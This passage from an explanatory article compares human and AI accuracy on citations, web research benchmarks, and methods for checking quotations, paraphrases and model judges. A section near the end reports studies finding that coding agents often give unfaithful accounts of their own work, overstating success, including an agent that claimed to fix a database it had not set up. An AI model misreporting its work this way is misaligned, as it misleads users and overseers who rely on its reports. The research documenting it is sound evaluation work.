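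The new figure may be too low. For 22 of the 46 studies, the researchers knew only the number of references and estimated the number of citations from an average of 1.56 per reference. These studies had an error rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for the 24 that needed no estimate. If some of the 22 had checked only one citation per reference, the adjustment would have made their error rates too low. The two groups may also differ in other ways, so 21.5% is not necessarily right either.

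Results from individual studies vary even more, from 6.7% to 83% in the 2015 review, partly because deciding what counts as an error takes judgement. In the 2025 review, raters mostly agreed, but one study found low agreement on minor errors. The estimates for major errors are therefore probably more reliable than the totals.

### Why do authors cite sources that don't support them?

The reviews contain counts of errors but much less information about how they happen. Some authors may read a paper, write about it from memory months later, and add the reference without opening the paper again. They would be working closed-book even though the source was available. Such an author might write "cancer" instead of "breast cancer" because they remember the gist of the paper but not its exact words.

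Some authors may cite a paper because another article cited it. Indirect references made up 5.3% of citations in the studies that counted them, which shows that authors don't always go back to the original source. An author who copies a claim and its reference from another article also copies any mistake in the claim. Such a mistake doesn't come from the author's memory, and opening the source would usually have revealed it. Jergas and Baethge recommend that authors declare they have checked the material they cite, and that editors and reviewers do spot checks.

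By these measures, medical authors do better than the two search-augmented models in *HalluHard*, which failed on 29% and 49% of their claims about medical guidelines. But those questions were deliberately difficult, while medical authors choose which claims to make and usually know the subject well. They also spend months on a paper, compared with the minutes a model takes to answer.

The standards for accepting a citation also differ. In one of their own studies, Baethge and Jergas accepted references for the statement that psychiatrists had long debated a subject if the cited papers were examples of the debate. A strict model judge might have failed those citations because no single paper stated that the debate was long-standing. The true gap between authors and models could therefore be smaller than the measured one.

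### Misreporting a source and inventing one

Human authors sometimes cite sources that don't exist. Long before chatbots, Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, warned readers that the sources cited in medical writing might be misquoted, unreliable and "occasionally even imaginary". The medical reviews can't be used to estimate how often this happened. Jergas and Baethge excluded references that researchers couldn't trace from the total, so an invented source would not have counted as an error.

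Other counts suggest that people invent references much less often than they misreport real ones. Topaz and colleagues found a fabricated reference in only 1 in 2,828 biomedical papers from 2023, and chatbots may have produced some of those. At a major error rate of 8%, a paper with 50 citations would have about four that the cited sources didn't support at all. The two problems could be equally common only if Topaz and colleagues missed nearly all the invented references.

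The motives are harder to compare. Most misreporting looks like carelessness or a failure of memory. Lehrer thought the misquotations she found were accidental, and when Tillinghast's reporters admitted an error, they named their own carelessness as a likely cause 68% of the time. A reference that nobody can trace may be invented, which suggests an intention to deceive, because authors normally know whether they have read a paper. It may also be a real reference that the author misremembered or copied from someone else's faulty list, as happened with the wrong title that Xu and colleagues found in 16 conference papers. The researchers in these studies didn't ask authors why they had cited sources that didn't exist.

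Even when everyone knows who wrote a disputed quotation, it can be hard to establish whether the writer misquoted someone deliberately. In 1991, the US Supreme Court heard a case in which the psychologist Jeffrey Masson accused the *New Yorker* writer Janet Malcolm of making up quotations by him, which she denied. The lower courts had ruled that the quotations, even if false, were not libellous as long as they were close to what he had said.

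*GhostCite* shows that language models working from memory invent sources far more often than published authors do.

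## Do models or people do better on the same search task?

Error rates for medical authors and newspaper reporters don't show how well people would answer the questions researchers ask chatbots. A fair comparison requires people who are good at the task. They and the models need the same questions, access to the same sources and the same amount of time, and their answers have to be scored by the same rules.

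A study that ignores these conditions can favour either side. Suppose a model has the Port Ellery press release in its context window, while someone who read it last week has to quote Ruth Pell from memory. The model will probably quote her more accurately, because people forget exact wording within seconds. But the person could have copied the sentence correctly with the page open, so the result mostly shows the advantage of having the page. A study favours people if it compares a model's 30-second answer with an article that a reporter researched for a day and an editor then checked. The article will probably contain fewer errors, but a day of checking might also have reduced the errors in the model's answer.

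Equal time is hard to define for models and people because a model can read dozens of pages while a person reads one. A short limit mostly tests speed, so a generous limit is a better test of how good an answer each can produce.

### Four tests with opposite results

People did much better than the best model in *Mind2Web 2* (2025) and *MERRIN* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026). Models did better than people in *K-BROWSECOMP* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). They also did better in *VeriWeb* (2025) when people had only 12 minutes per task.

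| Test | People | Tasks they did | Time limit | People's score | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind2Web 2* | 7 | 30 | None fixed | 54% | 28% (OpenAI deep research) |
| *MERRIN* | 5 | 50 | None fixed | 71% | 40% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| *VeriWeb* | 5 | 50 | 12 minutes | 22% | 33% (Gemini 2.5 Flash deep research) |
| *K-BROWSECOMP* | 4 | 60 | 30 minutes | 15% | 43% (GPT-5.5) |

The *VeriWeb* scores are the average share of each answer that was correct, while the other scores are the share of tasks with a fully correct answer.

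For *Mind2Web 2*, researchers at Ohio State University and Amazon collected 130 deliberately tedious tasks. One was to find the latest winner of the Pritzker Prize for architecture, the winner's highest degree, and two of their buildings, with the location, year and a link for each. An answer succeeded only if it met every requirement and cited pages that supported it. People visited an average of 110 pages per task and took 18 minutes. OpenAI deep research, the best of ten systems, took about 8 minutes and succeeded 52% as often as people did. With partial credit, people scored 79% and the system 54%.

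The questions in *MERRIN* require an image, a video or some other source besides text. One asks what year the Safari browser overtook Internet Explorer according to StatCounter, which requires reading a chart. Five undergraduates answered a random sample of the questions using web search without AI, and took about four minutes per question.

*VeriWeb* has 302 tasks that mostly require long lists of facts from many sources. It tested people on ten tasks from each of five difficulty levels and gave them 12 minutes per task, about as long as a deep research agent needed.

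The questions in *K-BROWSECOMP* are about obscure details of Korean life and culture. One describes a song that is the fourth track on a 2025 album, has a title of five Korean characters, and contains the word for "it's okay" seven times. Four native Korean speakers had one 30-minute attempt at each question and could use search engines but not language models.

None of these comparisons meets every condition for a fair test. In *Mind2Web 2*, people did a random 30 of the 120 tasks that the systems did. *MERRIN* also seems to compare people's score on a sample with Gemini's score on the full set, because Gemini's 40.1% matches 65 right answers out of 162. Random samples should be about as difficult as the full sets, so this difference is unlikely to explain gaps of 26 and 31 percentage points. Lee and colleagues did compare people and GPT-5.5 on the same 60 questions.

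The participants' skill is a bigger uncertainty. Those in *Mind2Web 2* had to pass two practice tasks first, but none of the four teams reports recruiting professional researchers or fact-checkers, who might have done better.

The tests also used models of different ages. The answers in *Mind2Web 2* date from April to June 2025, about a year before the Korean test of GPT-5.5. Model improvements during that year may explain part of the reversal, but people still did much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026. None of the four tests included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

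### How much time people had

In *VeriWeb*, people completed none of the 50 tasks in 12 minutes, and the time limit probably explains most of that result. The reference answers also came from people, but they had spent one to two hours on each task and revised their work after two teams of reviewers had checked it. The table shows how much of each answer was correct when people had 12 minutes.

| Difficulty | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI o3 |
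|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | 47% | 93% | 84% | 75% |
| Level 2 | 40% | 47% | 56% | 63% |
| Level 3 | 15% | 24% | 8% | 8% |
| Level 4 | 6% | 1% | 6% | 7% |
| Level 5 (hardest) | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The three models, all running as deep research agents, did far better than people on the easiest tasks. Both the models and the people got little right on the two hardest levels.

The researchers argue that people with unlimited time would score close to 100%, because people wrote the reference answers. This argument is circular, since any set of answers agrees with itself. A second group of people working for two hours might give different answers. The reference answers also contain mistakes. One of the paper's examples says the *Lusitania* sank in 1906, which is the year it was launched. It sank in 1915.

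Time also mattered in the Korean test, where people used the full 30 minutes without finding an answer on 44 of the 60 questions. But a longer limit might not have helped much. Lee and colleagues modelled their test on OpenAI's BrowseComp, and they say people with a browser can't solve BrowseComp's questions within two hours. GPT-5.5 reportedly scores 84% on BrowseComp.

In *MERRIN*, people would still beat Gemini, 59% to 34%, if every answer that took more than five minutes counted as wrong. Without that limit, people scored 12 points higher and Gemini 6 points higher. Google's deep research agent often used extra time poorly, and it ran out of time on a third of the questions after searching for up to 15 minutes.

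Repeated attempts didn't close the gap in *Mind2Web 2* either. OpenAI deep research succeeded at least once in three tries on 40% of tasks, below the 54% success rate of one person, even though three tries took about 25 minutes and a person took 18. A user would also have to recognise which of the three answers was right. When three people did the same task, at least one succeeded 83% of the time.

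### How the questions were chosen

To make a test difficult, researchers often remove questions that models can already answer. This makes models look worse compared with people, because they don't also remove questions that people find easy. Wang and colleagues tried their *MERRIN* questions on ChatGPT with web browsing and revised or dropped any that it consistently got right. People's 31-point lead was therefore measured on questions chosen partly because a model failed them, and would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

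In the Korean test, only half of the 60 questions went through such a filter, so comparing the halves shows what it might do. People wrote the 30 unfiltered questions. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the other 30, and the researchers kept only questions that both GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash had failed.

| | People | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to the 30 questions people wrote | 1 | 15 |
| Right answers to the 30 questions Claude wrote | 8 | 11 |
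| Wrong answers to all 60 | 7 | 24 |
| No answer, out of all 60 | 44 | 10 |

On the questions people wrote, GPT-5.5 was far ahead. On the filtered questions it led by three, which could easily be chance. The filter can't explain the whole change, because it would lower GPT-5.5's score but not raise people's. People may have found Claude's questions easier because the answer to each had to be on a single page. Claude's questions were also much more often about science and technology, and less often about entertainment.

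The way the questions were written favoured GPT-5.5. Lee and colleagues told their question writers to make each answer hard to find but easy to confirm, and to require at least four steps or conditions. Writers can do this by starting with an answer, such as a song, and looking for obscure facts that identify it. Few people would ever need to find a song by counting how often a word appears in its lyrics. A person has to open one set of lyrics after another, while a model can check many songs quickly.

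Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GISA*, argue that questions built backward from an answer often differ greatly from what people want to know, and that some may be impossible to solve by searching forward naturally. Fifteen graduate students specialising in information retrieval helped them build a test of 373 questions, starting from things people noted they were curious about while browsing websites. One question asks for a table of all South Korean presidents that shows which declared martial law.

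The best model answered only 19.3% of the *GISA* questions exactly right, partly because a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Most answers are tables with an average of 46 items. Someone who got each item right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would complete only 39% of 46-item tables perfectly. People's answers served as the answer key, so there is no human score to compare with the model's. *GISA* has the most natural questions of these tests, but it therefore can't show whether people or models do better.

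Another problem is that *VeriWeb* based its difficulty levels on the models' own results. It put a task in the easiest level if at least one model had completed it, and in the hardest if no model had made any progress. Models were therefore almost certain to do well on the easiest level and score zero on the hardest, while people's scores only show how they did on tasks that were easy or hard for models. Averaging the five levels reduces this problem, but gives each level the same weight even if it contains few of the 302 tasks. The averages of 22% and 33% are only a rough guide to who would do better on the full set.

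### What the task involved

People had an advantage when the answer was in a picture or video. In *MERRIN*, 47% of the material people consulted was video or images, compared with 13% for Gemini. People were also better at choosing sources. They ran about three searches per question and Gemini ran about nine, but 38% of the pages people visited were among the sources the question writers had identified. Gemini's figure was 1.8%, although that counts every address in its search results, not just the pages it opened.

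Some of the gap comes from the tools Gemini had. It answered 29% of questions correctly with its built-in search, which couldn't process video. A video tool raised this to 37.5%. The best score, 40.1%, came from a system in which a smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the pages and watched the videos for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Any detail the smaller model missed was hard for the larger one to recover.

Wang and colleagues then gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the correct pages, images and videos, so it didn't need to search. Its score rose to only 47.7%, well below that of the people who had to find the sources themselves. Gemini's main difficulty was therefore working out the answer from the sources. On the news questions that Suzgun and colleagues tested, by contrast, most errors came from the search. News articles state their facts in words, while many of the *MERRIN* questions require counting objects in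 a picture or finding the right moment in a video.

People also did relatively well on pages that change. In *Mind2Web 2*, 57 tasks involved live information such as prices or hotel room availability. Most systems did worse on these than on other tasks, while people did about as well or better. A system that can't use a live website may give an old price or make one up.

Models were better than people at working through many detailed conditions. One *Mind2Web 2* task asked for news articles that met several such conditions. Every person who tried it overlooked something and failed, while most of the systems interpreted the task and the articles correctly. The Korean questions also require keeping track of many conditions at once, which may be another reason people did so badly on them.

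### Different kinds of mistake

In *Mind2Web 2*, reviewers classified the errors in one answer per task from each of five systems and from people. OpenAI deep research gave a bad link, or a source that didn't support its answer, on 23% of the 30 tasks. The rate was at least 50% for each of the other four systems: ChatGPT Search, Perplexity Pro Search, OpenAI's Operator and an open-source agent from Hugging Face. The paper calls this a hallucination rate, but it counts expired links as well as fabrications.

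People invented no web addresses and left out nothing that a task asked for, but they made careless mistakes. One person listed the University of Waterloo, which is in Canada, as an American institution. Another correctly identified the Pritzker Prize winner, Liu Jiakun, but misspelled his name as "Lia". People's most common error was breaking one of the task's conditions, which OpenAI deep research did less often.

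Operator, which uses a browser much as a person does, often opened the right page but then gave a wrong address for it, a mistake people can avoid by copying and pasting. In one case, the address differed from the real one by a few words. A model that gives a web address that never existed may therefore have visited a real page rather than made up the source.

The undergraduates in *MERRIN* often found the right source but took the wrong information from it. In 43% of their wrong answers, they had miscounted, for instance by missing one album cover. Another 29% gave the wrong detail from the right source, such as a number from the wrong moment in a video. A further 14% were too vague, such as "conservation law" instead of "conservation of charge", and the last 14% were wrong in other ways.

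Those percentages, and the overall score of 71.4%, fit 14 wrong answers out of 49, so one of the 50 questions may have gone unscored. If so, people had the right source but misreported it on 10 of 49 questions, or about one in five. Counting things in a video is much harder than copying a sentence, so this result doesn't show how often people misreport written facts.

In the Korean test, people and GPT-5.5 differed most in how they failed, with people usually giving no answer and GPT-5.5 usually giving a wrong one. People answered only 16 of the 60 questions and got 9 right (56% of their answers), while GPT-5.5 answered 50 and got 26 right (52%). The model's answers were about as likely to be wrong as people's, but because it answered far more questions, it gave many more right answers and many more wrong ones. It answered 40% of all the questions wrongly, compared with 12% for people.

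Whether GPT-5.5 or people did better therefore depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Under the usual scoring, GPT-5.5 scores 26 and people score 9. If each wrong answer loses one point, as in the scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose for a confidence level of 50%, both score 2. With any larger penalty, people score higher. GPT-5.5 is still much more useful to readers who can quickly check a suggested answer, since a wrong suggestion wastes little of their time.

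### Checking the same claims

*Mind2Web 2* also includes a small comparison of a person and a model doing the same checking work. The model judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, made a series of yes-or-no decisions about each answer, such as whether a cited page supported a claim. To test it, the researchers had a person who knew the tasks well make the same 720 decisions on answers to 15 tasks.

The person and the judge model disagreed on 35 decisions. A developer who had worked on the judge reviewed these, discussed them with the person, and concluded that the person had been wrong 27 times and the judge 7 times. In the remaining case, two cited pages gave different years. Four of the judge's errors occurred because the evidence was in a collapsed section of the page that the software hadn't read. By this count, the person was wrong on 3.8% of the decisions and the judge on 1.0%.

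The result depends on one person, and the reviewer had helped build the system that came out ahead. Nobody reviewed the 685 decisions on which the two agreed, so any mistakes they shared went unnoticed. The judge also had detailed instructions for each task, which people had corrected by hand. Checking one claim at a time is easier than searching for facts and writing an answer, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that people did better on the tasks themselves. But it suggests that a person's check shouldn't automatically count as correct, especially when the work is long and repetitive.

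### Chatbots compared with search results

Many people who don't ask a chatbot read search results instead. In August 2026, NPR published a comparison of the two that it had run with NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online and rates the reliability of news sites. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that they put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a thousand-year-old monastery. Russia had shelled it, and Kremlin-aligned accounts had blamed Ukraine.

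According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots mostly challenged the false claims and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results also challenged the claims more often than not, but did worse than the chatbots.

A chatbot has an advantage in this test because it can reply that the question contains a false claim. A traditional search engine only lists pages, and some of them may repeat the claim. The test measured what each service showed its users, not what they would have concluded. Users might reject the claim after comparing several results, or believe it if they were in a hurry and read only the first headline.

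The chatbots' success seems to conflict with the false-premise test by Suzgun and colleagues, in which GPT-5 usually accepted the mistake. The results may differ because journalists and fact-checkers often write about prominent propaganda, so a search can find pages that refute it, but nobody would have written an article to correct a small error that researchers had just made up.

Chatbots still repeat some propaganda and can make it look well sourced. In an example from NewsGuard, chatbots were asked in Mandarin how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed. Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false story and cited AmigoNews.net, part of a network of 13 fake news sites. Both answers could have passed a check of whether the cited page supports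 the claim.

### The missing comparison

No study seems to have given people and current models the same web pages and counted how often each misquoted them or invented something. The four search tests mostly scored whether the final answer was right. *Mind2Web 2* also checked links, but it didn't test quotations, and its systems are from 2025. Liu and colleagues had people and models summarise the same documents, but their raters didn't count misquotations.

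The existing figures for quotations can't fill this gap, because no person did the medical-guideline task in which all of Claude Opus 5's quotations were genuine, and the reporters in Lehrer's study were quoting speech rather than an open page. A person who copies and pastes from a page would presumably make very few errors too. It is still unknown whether that person would misquote less often than a current model, or be less likely to invent a source when the pages didn't contain an answer.

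## How should a test measure quoting and summarising separately?

A fair comparison of people and models on the same pages would need different rules for quotations and summaries. Suppose one answer says that Ruth Pell thought the lower fare had helped but couldn't yet separate its effect from that of the new routes. Another answer quotes her as saying, "We believe the cheaper fare helped, but we can't yet tell it apart from the new routes." The paraphrase is good, but the quotation has been altered. A test that searches the press release for the exact wording fails both, and a test that asks whether the meaning matches passes both. A single "hallucination rate" based on either test therefore counts one of the sentences incorrectly.

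A test needs a separate rule for statements about what the model did, such as a claim that it read a report in full, because the evidence for them is in a log rather than on a web page.

### Saving the pages and dividing the answer

The evaluator should save the text of each page exactly as the model received it, along with a full copy as a browser displays it. Onweller and colleagues downloaded the cited pages only after the model had finished its report, so a page could have changed in between. Having both copies also helps the evaluator identify what caused a failure. If a quotation appears on the full page but not in the text the model received, the model must have got the words elsewhere, perhaps from memory. If the model received only half an article and summarised that half correctly, the page reader caused the problem, although the summary may still mislead people.

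The next step is to divide the answer into quotations, paraphrased claims and statements about the model's own actions. One sentence can contain all three. "I read the council's evaluation in full, and it agrees with Pell that 'the lower fare helped'" contains a statement that the model read the evaluation, a paraphrased claim about what it found, and a quotation.

Each claim also has to make sense on its own, so "It rose by 12%" becomes "Night ridership in Port Ellery rose by 12%". Software can do this work, but somebody should check a sample. In the test on medical guidelines by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 often quoted evidence where it should have used its own words. After the software removed the quotations, only 345 of the model's 792 sentences still counted as claims, compared with 658 of 674 for Claude Opus 5. A support rate based on the remaining claims covers less than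 half of Haiku's sentences.

### Checking a quotation

An evaluator can check each quotation in six steps:

1. Make spacing, dashes and quotation marks uniform in both texts, and remove footnote numbers from the source.
2. Split the quotation wherever dots mark a cut.
3. Search the saved page for the exact wording of each piece, in the original order.
4. If a piece is missing, find the closest passage and count the differences.
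5. Check that the page attributes the words to the same speaker.
6. Read the surrounding sentences to see whether the quotation gives a fair impression of them.

Choices in the first two steps can change which model looks better. In the test on medical guidelines, 56% of GPT-4.1 mini's quotations matched the source character for character, compared with 45% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. When the researchers ignored formatting and allowed marked omissions, Haiku led by 69% to 66%. A study should publish both the exact match rate and the rate under the looser rules.

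Quotations with marked cuts need particular care. Zhang and colleagues accepted a quotation with a cut if the pieces on either side appeared in the source in the same order. They ignored pieces shorter than ten characters, as long as at least two longer ones remained. As described, this rule would accept "but we can … separate it from the new routes" as Pell's words, because "but we can" is just long enough to count and appears inside "but we can't yet". Searching for whole words, with "can't" counted as one word, would catch this case. But a cut can also remove the whole word "not", so somebody has to read every quotation that contains a cut.

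The usual way to count differences is *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Changing "savage pay cuts" into "drastic pay reductions", as Perplexity did, takes two word substitutions. A quotation that fails the exact search was probably altered if it is within a small edit distance of a passage on the page, and probably invented if no passage is that close. The evaluator should set the cutoff for a small distance before seeing the results.

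The last two steps catch errors that comparing the wording cannot find, such as ChatGPT crediting the minister's remark to Volodymyr Zelensky, or a quotation from Pell leaving out "We think".

### Why a close match is not enough

Some tests accept a quotation if it is similar enough to the source, often with a threshold of about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose Pell later tells a reporter, "We have not decided to keep the one-dollar night fare after June." If a model quotes her without the word "not", it turns an open question into a decision, but the altered quotation still scores well on three common measures.

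| Measure | Result without "not" |
|---|---|
| Exact search | Not found |
| Edit distance | One word out of 12 |
| Character similarity | 0.97 |
| QUIP score | 0.81 |

Character similarity is 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the total number of characters in both texts. Pell's sentence has 65 characters and the altered version has 61, all of which match, so the score is 122/126.

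The *QUIP score*, short for Quoted Information Precision, is the share of a text's character sequences that also appear in the source. Researchers usually use overlapping sequences of 25 characters:

QUIP = sequences found in the source ÷ all sequences in the text

The altered quotation contains 37 such sequences. Seven of them run across the place where "not" used to be and don't appear in Pell's sentence, so the score is 30/37.

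Weller and colleagues introduced QUIP in *According to* (2023) to measure how much of a model's writing comes from a large collection of text, and it works better for that than for judging quotations or paraphrases. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang and colleagues compare the scores of three answers to a question about who has won the most NBA most valuable player awards. A passage from Wikipedia scored 94%, an answer from an ordinary Llama 2 model 4%, and an answer from the version trained to quote 61%. The Wikipedia passage didn't score 100% because of differences in how the researchers had processed the text. A good paraphrase can score low, and a high score doesn't show that the copied pieces belong together or that the named person said them.

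Researchers use different thresholds for accepting a quotation. *ChemQuests* (2025), a collection of chemistry questions, accepts text that is more than 80% similar to the source when an exact search fails. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that compares research papers, accepts quotations with a confidence score above 0.6. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) allows changes to up to 15% of the words, with a maximum of ten. All three would probably accept Pell's quotation with "not" missing. Loose matching is a reasonable way to find the passage a model's quotation came from, but an evaluator then has to check what changed.

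A perfect quotation can also fail a similarity test. *Models for minimalist RAG* (Subramanian, Gungor and Elango, 2026) labels a quotation "exact" if its similarity score is at least 0.8. The published code compares the quotation with the whole passage instead of the closest sentence, so a perfect 60-character quotation from a 600-character passage would score only 0.18 and count as inaccurate. To reach 0.8, even a perfect quotation has to be at least two-thirds as long as the passage. The paper reports that three small models quoted accurately 36% to 49% of the time, but those figures may depend as much on the length of the quotations as on their wording.

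### Judging a paraphrase

A paraphrase passes if it follows from the page, which researchers call *entailment*. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin et al., 2021) gives a formal definition. Roughly, an ordinary reader should agree that the statement is true "according to" the source.

A statement can follow from the page without appearing there word for word. "Night trips rose by about 12%" follows from the Port Ellery release, even though the release gives only the two totals. "The lower fare caused the rise" doesn't follow, even if it's true. A judge should also ignore information from other sources, because this is a test of faithfulness, not accuracy.

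A yes-or-no verdict treats all failures alike, so the evaluator should also grade how much each one matters.

| Grade | Effect on a reader | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | The page supports the claim | Night trips rose from 43,000 to 48,000. |
| Minor | The reader gets a detail wrong | The authority published the figures on Wednesday, not Tuesday. |
| Serious | The reader draws a conclusion that the page doesn't support | The one-dollar fare raised ridership by 12%. |
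| Reversed | The reader believes the opposite of what the page reports | Night ridership fell after the fare cut. |

Grades like these would help interpret the low support rate of Claude Opus 5 in the test on medical guidelines. Its quotations did not fully support 401 of its claims. Of these, 347 contained a detail missing from the quotation, and most of those details were elsewhere in the text the model had been given. In another 40, Claude made a recommendation sound stronger than it was, in 9 it applied a finding to too many people, and in 5 it presented an association as a cause. A doctor would probably worry more about these last 54 claims than about most of the 347.

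Entailment only tests what the summary contains, so it can't detect omissions such as the napping drivers' shorter shifts. To measure omissions, two people list the qualifications that a fair summary of each page must keep, before reading any answers. They then count how many of these each summary leaves out.

### Averaging Bias

Human graders can miss errors when they give a whole summary a single verdict. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examines four collections of summaries in which each summary is labelled faithful or unfaithful. Under the usual rule, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. The researchers suspected that graders instead pass a summary when most of it is right.

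Five models each judged every sentence of a summary separately, and each model's verdicts were combined in two ways. Under the strict score, a summary failed if any sentence failed. The average score was the share of sentences that passed. In two collections, the existing labels matched the average score better than the strict score for all five models. In the other two collections, this was true for three of the five models.

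Depending on the collection, between 2% and 40% of the summaries labelled faithful contained a sentence that all five models rejected. An annotator reviewed 78 of these sentences and judged 61 unfaithful. People also missed similar errors within single sentences. They had labelled one sentence faithful although it described a resolution as passing with unanimous support. The source recorded only that "the ayes have it".

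The study is better evidence that the labels contain errors than that people average across sentences when they judge a summary. The two collections with the clearest results are the least suitable for testing whether people average. HaluEval has 10,000 reference summaries from news articles, which count as faithful, and 10,000 altered versions. Its labels seem to come from how the summaries were made, not from people grading them. Strict and average scoring can disagree only about summaries that mix faithful and unfaithful sentences, and a manual check of 25 summaries from the other collection found only one of these.

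Whatever causes the errors, the remedy is to have people label each claim separately instead of judging the summary as a whole. Software can then apply the strict rule to those labels to identify which summaries fail.

### Comparing claimed actions with the log

Software can check many statements about a model's actions without a judge. To check a claim that the model read the city council's evaluation, it can look in the log for a successful request for that page and the text that came back. If the claim is that the model read the evaluation "in full", the software must also check that nothing cut the text short.

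The best figures on how often such statements are false come from programming, not web research. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 coding agents' reports on their own work with the session records and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%). In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, 69% overstated how well the task had gone. One agent said it had fixed a database, but its code discarded every instruction meant to set the database up.

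Their scoring rule would also suit web research. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records could establish. If the relevant records were missing, they left the claim unresolved. For example, a model's statement that it had compared two studies might describe reasoning that the log doesn't record. The statement would then be unresolved, because it couldn't be checked against the log.

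A model judge can miss unsupported claims even when it can see the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to compare coding agents' claims with their logs, then labelled 99 of the claims by hand. Haiku had accepted 37 of the 63 claims they found to be unsupported. The researchers published this result and drew no conclusions from Haiku's verdicts. Yang and colleagues report much better results for a detector based on GPT-6 Astra, which scored 93% on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. However, they built the detector and labelled the test reports themselves.

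A test should also measure omissions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' final messages referred to only about one action in eleven, but most readers don't need the rest. The evaluator should therefore list only the events a reader needs to know about, such as a page that failed to load, and count how many the answer leaves out.

The log may be misleading if it records only the text that a tool returned to the model. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) points out that this text can omit or misstate what the tool did. For example, if a tool cuts a list of results short without indicating this, a model that reports finding "only ten results" may be repeating the tool's mistake. The log should record both what each tool did and what it returned to the model.

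### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A model judge that is right 90% of the time can make a low error rate look almost three times as high as it is. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 claims are bad, and the judge catches 90% of the bad ones and passes 90% of the good ones. It flags 45 bad claims, but also 95 of the 950 good ones. The reported failure rate is therefore 14% instead of 5%, and about two-thirds of the flagged claims are actually good.

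An evaluator who knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake can work backwards to the true rate. *Sensitivity* is the share of bad claims that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of good claims that it passes. If *p* is the true share of bad claims, then

observed = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts real failures and the second counts false alarms. Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives

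observed = *p* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1), or 0.04/0.80, which is 5%.

The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen correction, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contains a similar derivation. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend the correction for all tests that use model judges. They also show that judges don't always exaggerate errors. The judge in the example overstates failure rates below 50% and understates those above, which makes good and bad systems look more alike than they are.

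The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from a sample of claims that people have labelled. In an example from Lee and colleagues, estimating the true rate to within a range of 10 percentage points takes about 200 labelled cases. When failures are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. If people had labelled only 100 good claims to estimate it, the corrected rate of 5% would have a margin of error of about 7 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 12%. With 1,000 good claims, the margin would be about 2 points.

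A poor judge makes the correction almost useless. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected rate becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. In the hand-coded sample of coding agents' claims, Haiku flagged 41% of the unsupported claims and 19% of the supported ones, so that quantity is about 0.22. An error of one percentage point in the observed rate would shift the corrected rate by more than four points.

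A high detection rate alone is also a bad reason to choose a judge. In the legal citation test in *Is this Citation on Point?*, GPT-4o mini caught 83% of the wrong pages under the stricter prompt, more than any other model listed, but it also rejected 64% of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 52% but rejected just 5% of the valid ones. It would be the better judge for estimating an error rate, because its verdicts separate good citations from bad ones much more clearly.

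An evaluator also has to account for how the labelled sample was chosen. Zhang and colleagues checked their judge on 70 claims about medical guidelines: 30 that it had called fully supported, 30 partly supported and 10 neither. Two of the researchers labelled the claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. Both agreed with all 30 "fully supported" verdicts but considered 4 or 5 of the "partly supported" claims fully supported, so the judge was slightly too strict. The researchers fixed the number of claims with each verdict, so an evaluator would have to weight the results by how common each verdict was in the full set before calculating sensitivity and specificity.

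A judge may also make different mistakes on different systems, so the safest approach is to label a sample of answers from every system. The margin of error should reflect that claims in the same answer tend to succeed or fail together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to comparisons between reviews of scientific papers, handles a similar problem by repeatedly resampling whole papers instead of single comparisons. In a test of web research, the evaluator would resample whole answers.

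### A scoring sheet for two systems

Imagine that two systems each answer 100 questions. In ten cases, the saved pages don't contain the answer. After checking and correction, the results look like this:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations with wrong words or the wrong speaker | 2 of 200 (1%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Paraphrased claims that the page doesn't support | 84 of 600 (14%) | 30 of 600 (5%) |
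| False statements about its own actions | 4 of 100 (4%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| All of these faults together | 90 of 900 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Faults graded serious or reversed | 30 of 90 | 12 of 90 |
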